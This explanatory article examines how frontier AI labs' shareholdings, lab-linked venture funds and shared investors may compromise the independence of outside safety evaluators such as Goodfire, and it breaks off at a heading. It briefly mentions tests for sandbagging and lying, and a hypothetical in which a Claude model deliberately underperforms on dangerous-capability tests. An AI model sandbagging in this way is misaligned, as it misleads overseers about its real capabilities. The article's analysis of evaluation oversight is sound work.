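# Equity stakes held by frontier AI labs in safety and evaluation startups

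## Why AI labs buy shares in companies that may test their models

In April 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, bought shares in Goodfire, a San Francisco startup that studies how AI models work internally. Developers may one day use tools like Goodfire's to help decide whether a new model is safe to release. Because Anthropic owns part of Goodfire, it is unclear whether Goodfire could judge Claude impartially.

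Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. Some have invested in safety startups, which are for-profit companies that sell tools or services for understanding, testing, securing or safeguarding AI systems. A lab can take a direct stake by buying shares with its own money, or it can lend its name to a venture fund that invests mainly other people's money. Goodfire has raised money both ways.

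Anthropic's direct stake in Goodfire was small. Goodfire raised $50 million in that round, according to its *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, gives a secondhand figure of $1 million for Anthropic's investment, which would be 2% of the round and a smaller share of the company. It was still Anthropic's first direct investment in another company, according to *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* (2025) by Menlo Ventures, the round's main investor.

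### What safety startups sell and what evaluators do

Goodfire works on mechanistic interpretability, the reverse engineering of neural networks. Training adjusts the billions of numbers that make up a modern AI model, but nobody writes down the steps by which the model reaches an answer, so its makers know what it does far better than they know why. Goodfire's first platform, Ember, let customers see and adjust the concepts active inside a model. A later product, Silico, is an AI agent that plans and runs experiments of this sort on a customer's own model, according to AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools*.

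Much of Goodfire's work has little to do with safety. SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026) reports that Goodfire found a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease by examining another company's biological model. The article also counts Goodfire among the "neolabs", research companies that look for new ways to train models. Customers can use interpretability tools to inspect or improve a model, so Goodfire is a supplier to model builders as well as a possible inspector of their work.

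An evaluator is an organisation outside the lab that tests a model and reports its findings. This work overlaps with selling products. For example, Apollo Research, an evaluator, published its plan for testing OpenAI's models, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), on a website that also advertises a product called Watcher.

Evaluators typically put questions or scenarios to a model and analyse the responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains. Some tests measure ability, for example at hacking or biology. Others look for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things nobody assigned, and a few examine the lab's own safety procedures. The lab may respond to the results before testing starts again. If a model is good at hacking, the lab may make it refuse hacking requests from the general public. If a model misbehaves, the lab may disclose this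 or postpone the release.

Labs report much of this in a system card, a document that describes a new model's abilities, risks and tests. The card that OpenAI issued for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 includes tests by outside groups. Irregular, a security company, and two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute, tested the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Apollo Research tested for sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Sandbagging would make a low score on the other tests unreliable.

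Labs can buy shares only in evaluators that are companies, not in government institutes or nonprofits. Most evaluators operate as nonprofits, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), so these companies are a minority.

Nonprofit evaluators also have ties to the labs. An evaluator can depend on a lab for nearly everything it needs without selling it any shares. In its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the nonprofit METR (2026) listed what OpenAI had supplied: the final model, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual safeguards), the model's unedited chain of reasoning, a guide to setting up the tests, and answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report before publication. METR says in *Our current approach to assessing risks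 of loss of control* that it takes no payment for such work but does accept access to the models and free use of them.

Who the evaluator is matters more because test results are open to dispute. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to learn much from the results about how a model behaves outside the test. Evaluators must also decide which scenarios to try, how long to keep trying and how worrying a strange result is, and a financial interest can influence these judgments.

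### How a venture round works

Suppose two founders start a company called Plumbline, which tests AI models. They own all 8 million shares and need $10 million to hire researchers and rent computers.

Investors agree to value Plumbline at $40 million before they put in any money. This pre-money valuation sets the share price at $5 ($40 million divided by 8 million existing shares). Plumbline then creates 2 million new shares and sells them at that price, raising $10 million. It now has 10 million shares, and the added cash brings its post-money valuation to $50 million. The investors own 20% of the company, which is their $10 million divided by the post-money valuation.

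The founders still hold 8 million shares, but these now make up 80% of the company instead of all of it. Investors call this dilution. The founders' stake is still worth $40 million on paper (80% of $50 million), but they have a smaller share of the votes.

One investor usually leads the round. Plumbline's lead investor invests $7 million, negotiates the price and terms, and takes a seat on the board, which appoints the chief executive and approves large decisions such as a sale of the company. An AI lab invests $1 million and gets 2% of the shares but no board seat. Other investors provide the remaining $2 million.

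A year later Plumbline sells another 2.5 million shares at $20 each, raising $50 million at a pre-money valuation of $200 million. The sale dilutes all existing shareholders.

| Holder | Shares | After the first round | After the second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 8,000,000 | 80% | 64% |
| Lead investor | 1,400,000 | 14% | 11.2% |
| AI lab | 200,000 | 2% | 1.6% |
| Other first-round investors | 400,000 | 4% | 3.2% |
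| Second-round investors | 2,500,000 | none | 20% |

The lab's percentage stake has shrunk, but it is worth $4 million, four times what the lab paid. An owner's financial interest in a startup can therefore grow even as its percentage falls.

Lead investors are often venture funds, which get most of their money from limited partners (pension funds, university endowments, rich families, and sometimes corporations). Limited partners risk no more than they put in, and they normally have no say in which companies the fund invests in. The general partner runs the fund, picks the startups, votes the shares, and takes a yearly fee plus a cut of the profits, customarily about a fifth.

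A special-purpose vehicle is a simpler arrangement, a company or partnership that exists to hold one investment. Twenty people who each want $50,000 of Plumbline's shares can pool their $1 million in one vehicle, and Plumbline's shareholder list will show one name instead of twenty.

Because of these structures, an outsider can learn little from a fund's name about whose money is in it or who votes its shares. The Anthology Fund, for example, is associated with Anthropic, but Anthropic said when it launched the fund with Menlo Ventures that the $100 million comes from Menlo.

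### What the labs want, and what the founders want

In corporate venture capital, an operating company buys minority stakes in startups. The company wants the shares to rise, as any investor does, but it usually also wants something for its main business, such as new customers or an early look at technology that might help or threaten it.

Anthropic said the aim of its Anthology Fund was "to accelerate the development of groundbreaking AI applications". The startups get access to Anthropic's products and research, along with $25,000 in free credits for its models. Anthropic has a commercial reason to support them, because a startup that builds its product on Claude will keep paying for Claude after the credits run out. Trust and safety tools were one of five areas in which the fund planned to invest, along with others such as consumer products and AI infrastructure.

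Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for the Goodfire purchase. He called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for turning opaque neural networks into systems that people can understand and steer. There is decent evidence that he meant it. Anthropic had raised $3.5 billion the month before and had named interpretability research as one use for the money, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic-Backed Goodfire Raises $50 Million to Access AI’s ‘Internal Thoughts’*. With that much new cash, Anthropic had little to gain from even a very good return on a $1 million investment.

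Getting an early look at new technology is a common motive in corporate venture capital, though neither statement mentions it. Goodfire said in its announcement that it planned "targeted initiatives with frontier model developers". The chance to exchange ideas presumably also appealed to both sides.

A lab might also invest to win favor with a company that could later evaluate its models. No public evidence supports this in Goodfire's case, and the timing counts against it. As late as January 2026, Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, complained that nobody was forcing the labs to work with outside experts, as The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports. In April 2025, there was no obvious evaluator role for Goodfire to fill. But an innocent motive doesn't rule out a later conflict of interest, because the lab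 still holds its shares if the startup takes on different work, such as testing the lab's models.

Founders have their own reasons to accept investment from labs, most obviously money. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that for evaluators, "to a degree, the problem, as always, is money." He doubted that the field had a workable business model yet.

Access to a lab's models may be worth more to an interpretability company than the lab's money, because the company has to study a model's internals, which it can't do through the public interface. Anyone can download an open model and examine it, and Menlo Ventures touted Goodfire's work on one, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. But only Anthropic can grant access to Claude's internals. Neither Goodfire nor Menlo said that Anthropic's investment came with that access, though a founder might reasonably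 expect a shareholder to consider a request for it.

Investment from a well-known lab also lends credibility to a startup less than a year old, which helps it attract customers and recruits. Amodei's endorsement appeared in both companies' announcements, and Menlo presented Anthropic's participation as a "show of conviction". But the investment could also put off the lab's rivals, who might not want to show their models to a company that a competitor partly owns.

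### Why the question matters more in late 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump announced a voluntary accord that executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia had signed. According to NPR, the companies promised, among other things, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Legislators have begun to call for outside auditors too. Outside testing, which labs used to commission when it suited them, is becoming an obligation to the public, so it now matters more whether the evaluators are independent.

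On 16 November 2026, OpenAI named its first group of "embedded assessors", outside researchers who work within the lab for a time. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI tied the programme to its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. So Goodfire did become an assessor of a frontier lab, but of OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, which evidently was not deterred by Anthropic's stake in the startup.

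It is unclear how much Goodfire will judge anything. Its researchers will monitor training runs and look for the causes of unwanted behaviour. They will report mainly to OpenAI's staff, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. The blogger thezvi wrote in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looked a lot like contract work. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) found the terms of Goodfire's assessment the vaguest of the four.

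OpenAI also considered buying all of Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. The talks ended without a deal. According to IT之家's retelling of the story, Goodfire's managers believed the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several AI developers. Having several customers is the best commercial argument for trusting such a startup, because shading its findings to please one lab would put its business with the others at risk. The argument is weakened by the fact that these customers are all labs, and none of them wants bad news about its own models.

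Labs currently choose their own evaluators, which experts consider a problem in itself, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic chose Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' own industry body, acknowledges that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models. A rule barring every company in which a lab owns shares would leave even fewer evaluators to choose from.

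## The OpenAI Startup Fund and the Anthology Fund

A rule barring evaluators in which a lab owns shares might not cover startups backed by the two venture funds most closely tied to frontier labs. OpenAI has said that it is not an investor in the OpenAI Startup Fund, and Anthropic says that Menlo Ventures provides the money for the Anthology Fund. If so, a startup could take millions of dollars from either fund without giving the lab any shares. Whether the startup could judge the lab fairly depends on who supplies the money, picks the companies and keeps the profits, and on what the lab gives and receives.

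### The OpenAI Startup Fund

The fund began in 2021 with $175 million from Microsoft, one of OpenAI's main backers, and other outside investors whom OpenAI calls its partners. Nongaap's *OpenAI Startup Fund*, a newsletter article that draws on public filings, counts 14 investors as of May 2023. Most of their names are not public. A private fund has to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, when it raises money, but the notice gives only the amount and the number of investors. One known investor is the University of Michigan's endowment, which also had money in OpenAI itself, according to Mathews (2023), in *Sam Altman quietly got $75M from the University of Michigan*. (The $75 million went to a different fund, which Altman was raising outside his job at OpenAI.)

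Quartz pointed out that a company normally supplies the money for a venture fund it sets up. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, instead raised the OpenAI Startup Fund's money from outsiders. He also made the investment decisions and legally owned the fund. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman has handed over control of OpenAI startup fund*, OpenAI said this was the quickest way to get the fund running. The arrangement, which OpenAI called temporary, lasted more than two years.

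OpenAI also said that the arrangement involved "no personal investment or financial interest from Sam". If so, Altman must have waived the general partner's fee and share of the profits or let someone else receive them.

Altman still controlled the investments, though. Some members of OpenAI's board worried that he was using the fund "to skirt accountability from OpenAI's nonprofit governance structure", according to a New York Times report that Nongaap quotes. The board could fire Altman as chief executive, and briefly did so in November 2023, but he, not the company, owned the fund. OpenAI later said that an independent investigation had found no wrongdoing by Altman over product safety or the company's finances.

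Altman's control ended with a filing dated 29 March 2024. Hu reported in *OpenAI removes Sam Altman's ownership of its Startup Fund* that control had passed to Ian Hathaway, a partner at the fund since 2021. Hathaway had already overseen the fund's accelerator, a programme for very young startups, and led several of its investments.

This separated the fund from Altman, but it's less clear that it separated it from OpenAI. Clark reported in *Who Could Lead OpenAI's VC Fund?* that OpenAI was looking for an experienced venture capitalist to run the fund while Altman still owned it. OpenAI's representatives were also telling investors that a second fund would be far larger than the first. A company doesn't usually recruit the manager of a fund it has no say over. OpenAI's influence may not rest on any legal right, since the fund benefits from using OpenAI's name and OpenAI could presumably withdraw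 it.

### Side vehicles, holdings and a second fund

The fund has also raised money through special-purpose vehicles, starting shortly before the handover to Hathaway. The SEC's *Form D* (2024) for the first vehicle dates from 2 February 2024, and the SEC received the notice for a second on 25 April. The first vehicle's listed address was 3180 18th Street in San Francisco, which Nongaap identifies as OpenAI's address. By December 2024 the fund had disclosed five vehicles worth a total of $114.2 million, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI Startup Fund raises $44M in its largest SPV yet* (2024). It planned to use them to support companies it already owned and to make new investments.

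The later figures are less certain. Ithildin's *OpenAI Startup Fund SPVs*, an anonymous compilation of SEC filings, lists amounts for the same five vehicles totaling $129.2 million. TechCrunch had called the fifth vehicle the largest, but the compilation shows the fourth slightly ahead, so the extra $15 million may be money the fourth raised after December 2024. A sixth vehicle had raised nothing when it filed its first notice in August 2025. According to the compilation, Hathaway signed the notices for all six, and Altman's name appears on none of them.

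Each vehicle can have its own investors. So when a startup announces an investment from "the OpenAI Startup Fund", the shares may belong to the original fund, to one of the vehicles, or to several of them. To disclose its owners properly, an evaluator would have to name the vehicle and its investors.

When Hathaway took over, OpenAI publicised its holdings in Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers; Cursor, which makes a coding tool; Speak, which teaches languages; and Ambience Healthcare. None of them is a safety startup. But OpenAI chose them to highlight Hathaway's record and wasn't publishing a full portfolio, so the list doesn't rule out security or testing companies.

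By early 2024 the fund, which had raised $175 million, held more than $325 million in gross assets, a paper gain of about $150 million. Under the customary 80/20 split, about $120 million of that would go to the limited partners and $30 million to whoever was entitled to the general partner's share. OpenAI said it had not invested in the fund, so it would get none of the gain as an investor.

The sums have since grown much larger. In August 2026 SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor for $60 billion in stock, according to Newcomer's *Two Huge Exits Show the Power of a16z’s Megafund Model*. At that price, each 1% of Cursor was worth $600 million. If the OpenAI fund still held its Cursor shares, Microsoft and the other limited partners made large gains, and the fund now owns stock in SpaceX, which competes with OpenAI.

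OpenAI lent its name to the first fund, which outside investors financed, and in return got closer contact with companies that could become large customers for its models.

A second fund may have changed these terms. Everything Startups' *OpenAI Startup Fund*, an entry in a directory of investors, lists a $400 million fund announced on 30 August 2026, with OpenAI reportedly as the only investor. The fund's listed investments range from $1 million to $25 million each, from seed rounds up to Series C. A directory entry is weak evidence for a change this big, and it needs confirmation from a filing or from OpenAI. If the entry is right, OpenAI now has an ordinary corporate venture fund.

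### The Anthology Fund

Anthropic and Menlo Ventures launched the Anthology Fund in 2024. It is $100 million that Menlo has reserved inside several of its own funds, mainly the sixteenth and seventeenth, rather than a separate fund. When Menlo backs an Anthology startup, one of these funds pays for the shares. Menlo described this reserve in slides for a meeting of the Washington State Investment Board, which invests pension money for the state's public employees. The slides were published with the board's *Private Markets Committee Meeting Minutes* (2025).

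Anthropic's statement that Menlo finances Anthology is therefore true but omits Menlo's limited partners, of which Washington is one of the largest. At the September 2025 meeting, the committee recommended putting up to $175 million into Menlo's seventeenth fund, which had a $650 million target. A limited partner in that fund gets a share of Anthology whether or not it is interested in Anthropic. Albourne, which presented alongside the board's staff, viewed Anthology favourably but advised monitoring it to make sure it stayed in line with Menlo's core strategy.

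Menlo also described in its slides how it planned to invest the money. Pre-seed investments go to companies that may be little more than founders with an idea. Series A and B are the larger rounds that follow the seed round.

| Stage | Money reserved | Number of investments | Size of each | Target ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $20 million | 35 to 40 | $300,000 to $1 million | 1% to 10% |
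| Seed | $40 million | 7 to 10 | $2 million to $5 million | 15% |
| Series A and B | $40 million | 2 or 3 | $10 million to $15 million | 15% |

Menlo would invest small sums in most of the companies and put most of the money into about a dozen in which it wants a substantial stake. Ten seed investments would average $4 million. If $4 million buys 15% of a company, the company is worth about $27 million after the round. Three later investments would average $13.3 million, which for the same 15% implies a value of about $89 million. A 15% stake is slightly more than the lead investor got in the Plumbline example, and far more than the 2% or less that Anthropic bought in Goodfire.

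Menlo's partners choose the companies after founders apply online, meet the team and go through due diligence (an investor's checks on a company before investing). Menlo Ventures' *Powering AI Innovation* names six partners as the investors behind Anthology and says they will "work closely" with Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, its then product chief, Mike Krieger, and others at the lab. The page describes this as joint support for startups and mentions no vote or veto for Anthropic.

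But Anthropic's interests do affect which startups the fund backs. Menlo Ventures' *Q2 2025 Update from the Anthology Fund* (2025) lists three kinds of investment, one of which is in "companies with strategic benefit to Anthropic". Startups don't have to build on Claude, according to the update, but Menlo wants "some key alignment with Anthropic". Matt Murphy, the Menlo partner who leads Anthology, also led Menlo's investment in Anthropic, so he should have a good idea of what the lab would like, and Anthropic may not need a veto for its interests to be considered.

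### What the startups, Menlo and Anthropic get

Besides receiving money, Anthology startups can use desks in Menlo's offices, attend events with Anthropic's technical staff, and present their work at demo days twice a year. In its 2025 slides, Menlo promised quarterly meetings with Anthropic executives, an early look at product plans and "likely early versions of models". By August 2025, startups were getting $30,000 in free credits for Anthropic's models, up from $25,000, and $100,000 in credits for Amazon's cloud service.

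Most of the Anthology Fund's benefits are standard treatment for a startup that might become a good customer, but early access to models matters more to an evaluator. A company that makes tax software with Claude can wait for the public release, while a company that tests models before release can't do its work without early access. If Menlo funded such a company through Anthology, membership might give it access that other evaluators have to negotiate.

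Menlo also benefits. It told Washington that the partnership brings it strong founding teams before they become expensive, and that Anthropic's brand helps it beat other investors competing for the same startup. Menlo and Anthropic also share information and contacts, according to the board's minutes.

Anthropic pays very little for its part in the arrangement. Menlo's plan would cover 44 to 53 companies if none receives money twice. At $30,000 per company, the credits would total at most $1.6 million at list price, and they cost Anthropic less than that to provide. Anthropic also contributes its executives' time and its reputation. In exchange, it gets a group of startups that know its products well, while others finance the fund.

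The profits from the shares go to Menlo's funds. For example, in August 2026 the payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter, an Anthology company that gives customers a single way to reach many AI models, for around $8 billion, according to Newcomer. Each 1% that Menlo's funds held would bring in $80 million. Ignoring what the shares cost, the customary split would give Menlo's partners about $16 million of that and the limited partners about $64 million. Nothing in Anthropic's announcement or Menlo's slides indicates that Anthropic gets a share of the profits.

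Menlo had invested in more than 30 companies through Anthology by August 2025. Despite the stated interest in trust and safety tooling, Goodfire is the only safety startup named in the 2025 update. The others named are Wispr Flow (voice dictation), Abacus (AI for tax teams), Chai Discovery (drug discovery), Turing (data and skilled workers for AI labs), and OpenRouter. Menlo hadn't announced every investment, so there may be more safety companies. Still, the named companies look like the portfolio of a general AI investor rather than a safety fund.

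| | OpenAI Startup Fund | Anthology Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the money? | Microsoft and other outside partners supplied the first $175 million. OpenAI is reportedly the only investor in the $400 million second fund. | Menlo's limited partners, through $100 million that Menlo reserves in its own funds |
| Who chooses the companies? | Altman until 2024, then Hathaway | Menlo's partners, who look for alignment with Anthropic |
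| Who keeps the gains? | The outside partners and the general partner in the first fund; mainly OpenAI in the second, if the report is right | Menlo's partners and limited partners |
| What does the lab give? | Its name, and reportedly the money for the second fund | Its name, credits, executives' time and early access to models |
| What does the lab get? | Ties to likely customers | Ties to likely customers and a say, at least informally, in what Menlo looks for |

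### Investments in OpenAI's own name

OpenAI also buys shares directly. In January 2026 it invested in Merge Labs, a startup developing brain-computer interfaces that use ultrasound instead of implanted electrodes. Merge hopes to reach more neurons with less surgery. It raised $252 million in its seed round, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup*, but OpenAI's share of that is unknown. The two companies also agreed to work together on scientific AI models and research tools.

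Merge Labs isn't an evaluator, but the deal is relevant because Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is one of its founders and is therefore on both sides of the transaction. A higher price per share benefits the founders, who give up less of the company for the same money, while a lower price benefits OpenAI. OpenAI could say of the Startup Fund that Altman had no financial interest in it and that the company had no money at risk, but OpenAI does have money at risk in Merge Labs.

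OpenAI has also bought shares in Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity startup whose work is much closer to safety. In direct purchases like these, the lab supplies the money, chooses the company, and keeps any gain on its shares.

### Is there a conflict if the lab put in no money?

The labs could argue, with some justification, that they have no conflict of interest where they have invested nothing. A lab without shares gains nothing directly when the startup becomes more valuable, can't vote at shareholder meetings, and has no shareholder's right to see the accounts. If Anthropic hired an Anthology company to test Claude, nobody could accuse it of doing so to raise the value of its own investment.

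However, the main worry about an evaluation is that the evaluator will go easy on the lab, and it may have reasons to do so that don't involve the lab's money. Suppose Plumbline raised its seed round from Anthology, and Menlo owns 15% of the company while Anthropic owns none. Plumbline then finds that a new Claude model deliberately does badly on tests of dangerous abilities, and must decide how bluntly to say so in public.

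Plumbline might well worry about losing early access to Claude and about its next funding round, though not about losing $30,000 in credits. Menlo says that after a small first investment it usually aims to lead the next round, and it looks for companies aligned with Anthropic. A public quarrel with Anthropic could therefore hurt Plumbline's chances of getting that investment. Plumbline's founders would understand this without any threat from Anthropic.

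Menlo also has its own interest in what Plumbline publishes because it owns shares in Anthropic. It first invested in early 2023 and led a large round the following year. Menlo told Washington that its AI strategy included a major position in a company that makes foundation models.

Washington's board had put $80 million into two special-purpose vehicles through which Menlo invested in Anthropic, and by June 2025 its stake in them was worth $128 million. A report that lowered Anthropic's value by 1% would cost the board $1.28 million. Suppose Menlo's seventeenth fund had paid $4 million for its shares in Plumbline. Washington's $175 million would make up about 27% of that fund at its target size, so the board would lose about $1.08 million if Plumbline failed completely, less than it would lose from a 1% fall in Anthropic's value.

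The board has no say in what Plumbline publishes. Menlo might, particularly if one of its partners sat on Plumbline's board. Menlo's partners also receive a share of the profits from both investments. Their proportions will differ from Washington's, but an investor with a large holding in a lab and a small one in its evaluator will generally care more about the lab.

This argument has limits. Nonprofit evaluators also depend on labs for access to models, so venture funds are not the only source of that pressure. Menlo would want Plumbline to have many customers, and other labs would be unlikely to trust a tester known for protecting Anthropic. A single harsh report might do little to Anthropic's value, or might raise it if customers took the report as a sign of candour. There is no public evidence that a company in either fund has softened a finding to please a lab. These points affect how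 likely the conflict is to do damage, but it still exists because Plumbline's owners and managers have reasons to prefer a mild report.

The first OpenAI fund raises less of this concern, on the known facts. Microsoft has invested in both OpenAI and the fund, but it is only a limited partner in the fund. Hathaway makes the decisions, and OpenAI hasn't said whether he also owns shares in the lab. While Altman controlled the fund, an evaluator that took its money and was testing OpenAI would have had OpenAI's chief executive in charge of one of its shareholders. His lack of a financial interest would have given the evaluator little reassurance. If OpenAI did put up the $400 million for the second fund, it can no longer say that it has nothing invested.

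## Direct stakes, personal stakes and shared investors

Share ownership can link a lab to an evaluator in three ways. The lab has a direct stake if it owns part of the evaluator. A founder or executive of the lab who privately owns part of the evaluator has a personal stake. A person or fund that owns part of both companies is a shared investor.

In the Plumbline example, an AI lab paid $1 million for 2% of the shares. The lab can vote those shares at shareholder meetings, and it gains $1 million if they double in price. If the lab's co-founder had bought them with her own savings instead, she would get the gain and the votes, and the lab could truthfully say it had no investment in Plumbline. Or suppose neither of them bought shares, but Plumbline's lead investor, with 14% of the company and a seat on its board, also owned part of the lab. The lab could still deny having a stake, even though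 a member of Plumbline's board worked for a firm that made money whenever the lab did well.

A disclosure rule that covered only the lab's own investments would miss personal stakes and shared investors. Goodfire's case suggests that this gap would be serious, because Anthropic's stake in the company is tiny and at least four of Goodfire's other investors also own part of Anthropic.

### Goodfire's funding rounds

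Goodfire raised $7 million in its seed round, about six months before the Series A, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI interpretability startup Goodfire raises $50M in funding* (2025). Lightspeed Venture Partners and Menlo took part, and Menlo used money it had reserved for the Anthology Fund.

Menlo then led Goodfire's $50 million Series A in April 2025. Deedy Das, the Menlo partner responsible for the investment, joined the board. According to Menlo Ventures, Goodfire was the first Anthology company to raise a full Series A. Lightspeed invested again, and Anthropic joined the round alongside B Capital, Work-Bench, Wing and South Park Commons.

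In February 2026 Goodfire raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. B Capital led this Series B. The press release in Venture Capital Access Online's *AI Lab Goodfire Raises $150M at $1.25B Valuation to Design Models* (2026) lists Menlo and Lightspeed among the existing investors. The new investors included Salesforce Ventures, Salesforce's investment arm, and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive.

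Anthropic probably didn't buy more shares in Goodfire's Series B. Neither list of the round's investors includes Anthropic, and although both end with "others", startups like to advertise a famous investor, as Goodfire had done ten months earlier. Anthropic presumably kept the shares it already had, since investors can rarely sell shares in a young private company.

### Whose money was it?

Sources disagree about whether Anthropic itself bought shares in Goodfire's Series A. *If AI Writes All the Code Then Why Did Anthropic Invest*, a trade report from AIM Research, says the $1 million came through the Anthology Fund. If so, the money would have been Menlo's, and Anthropic might own no part of Goodfire.

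The trade report is almost certainly wrong that the Anthology fund paid for the Goodfire stake. Menlo, which manages the fund and would know if it had paid, called the purchase a direct investment by Anthropic. Goodfire listed Anthropic and Menlo as separate investors, and Amodei spoke of "our investment". PYMNTS, citing The Information, also described the purchase as Anthropic's first investment in another startup.

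AIM Research's account is also inconsistent. It calls the purchase Anthropic's first startup investment, but Anthology had already bought shares in Goodfire's seed round. If Anthology's money counted as Anthropic's, the Series A couldn't have been the first. AIM Research most likely treated the two rounds as one, which would have been an easy mistake because Menlo describes Anthology as a fund that it and Anthropic "co-lead".

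### The size of Anthropic's stake

Neither Goodfire nor Menlo disclosed the amount of Anthropic's investment when they announced the round. The $1 million figure comes from AIM Research and from IT之家's secondhand account. AIM Research also reports a $250 million valuation, but it got the source of the money wrong, so both numbers deserve some caution. The valuation is at least plausible, because it implies that the Series A investors bought about a fifth of Goodfire for their $50 million, an ordinary share for a round of this kind.

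If $250 million was the post-money valuation, Anthropic's $1 million bought 0.4% of Goodfire. If the Series B valuation of $1.25 billion was also post-money, the new investors got 12% of the company for their $150 million, which would have diluted Anthropic's stake to 0.352%, worth $4.4 million.

Startups don't always make clear whether a valuation includes the new money, but it makes little difference here.

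| Do the valuations include the new money? | Stake after Series A | Stake after Series B | Value at the Series B price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both do | 0.40% | 0.35% | $4.4 million |
| Only the Series B valuation does | 0.33% | 0.29% | $3.7 million |
| Only the Series A valuation does | 0.40% | 0.36% | $5.0 million |
| Neither does | 0.33% | 0.30% | $4.2 million |

The true percentage may be slightly lower, because startups often create extra shares for employees when they raise money. A mistake about the size of the cheque would matter more, since the stake is proportional to it. But even if Anthropic had invested $5 million, it would have owned only 2% of Goodfire after the Series A.

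On any of these figures, the shares are worth very little to Anthropic. Its revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to thezvi, or about $7.6 million an hour. Its Goodfire shares are worth roughly 35 minutes of that revenue. If OpenAI had gone ahead and bought Goodfire for $5 billion, Anthropic would have received about $17.6 million, or less than two and a half hours of revenue.

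Anthropic is unlikely to do anything improper to protect a $1 million stake in Goodfire. The shares might still give it other benefits, such as a look at Goodfire's accounts or a friendly hearing from its managers. But if money does bias Goodfire's judgment of Claude, the $1 million probably won't be the reason.

### Investors that own parts of both companies

Goodfire's other investors have far more money in Anthropic than Anthropic has in Goodfire. Four of Goodfire's investors are on a list of Anthropic's key investors that Reuters compiled in October 2026 and KSL published. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* gives an estimate of Menlo's Anthropic holding that it attributes to Bloomberg.

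| Investor | In Goodfire | In Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures | Seed round (through Anthology), Series A as lead investor, Series B; a board seat since the Series A | Investor since 2023; put more than $500 million into the 2024 Series D; joined the 2025 Series E; holding reportedly worth more than $14 billion |
| Lightspeed Venture Partners | Seed round, Series A, Series B | Led the $3.5 billion Series E in March 2025; co-led the $13 billion Series F that September |
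| Salesforce Ventures | Series B | Joined the $450 million Series C in 2023 and the Series E |
| Eric Schmidt | Series B | Personal investment of unknown size |

The size of Menlo's stake in Goodfire isn't public. If it is 15%, which is what Menlo aims for in its larger Anthology investments, it would be worth about $188 million at the Series B valuation. Menlo's holding in Anthropic would then be worth about 75 times as much.

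Who holds shares in whom matters as well as the size of the stake. Anthropic's shares in Goodfire give it a reason to want Goodfire to prosper, but Menlo's shares in Anthropic are the ones that could soften a report on Claude. If Anthropic sold its Goodfire shares, Menlo would still have its board seat and its $14 billion.

Some facts reduce the concern. Das, who sits on Goodfire's board, is not the partner who led Menlo's investment in Anthropic. He is also only one director, and B Capital, which isn't on the Reuters list, led Goodfire's latest and largest round. Goodfire's current job is to assess OpenAI, and Menlo would if anything have an interest in a harsh assessment, because bad news about OpenAI could help Anthropic, its main competitor.

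Menlo's large holding also doesn't let it control Anthropic. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, describes a share structure that gives a company owned by the co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. A separate trust can elect a majority of the board. Menlo might be able to influence Goodfire for Anthropic's benefit, but it could hardly make Anthropic take part.

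LMArena, which helps developers compare the quality of their models' output, is in a similar position to Goodfire. It raised $150 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $1.7 billion. Lightspeed was among the investors, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026). Lightspeed, which led one of Anthropic's largest rounds, therefore owns part of a company whose results can make Claude look better or worse than its rivals.

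This looks like a weaker tie than Menlo's to Goodfire, because Felicis and the University of California's investment arm led the round and Lightspeed was one of at least eight investors. Still, customers who use LMArena's results to choose between models might reasonably want to know about the tie.

Shared investors are common because relatively few funds can afford to invest heavily in AI, and those that can tend to back many companies. ICONIQ Capital has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Microsoft, long one of OpenAI's main backers, has also invested in Anthropic, according to SmartAsset, and Work-Bench counts Microsoft among Goodfire's industry partners. An evaluator that refused money from every investor in a frontier lab would turn away much of the venture capital industry.

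### How visible the shared investors are

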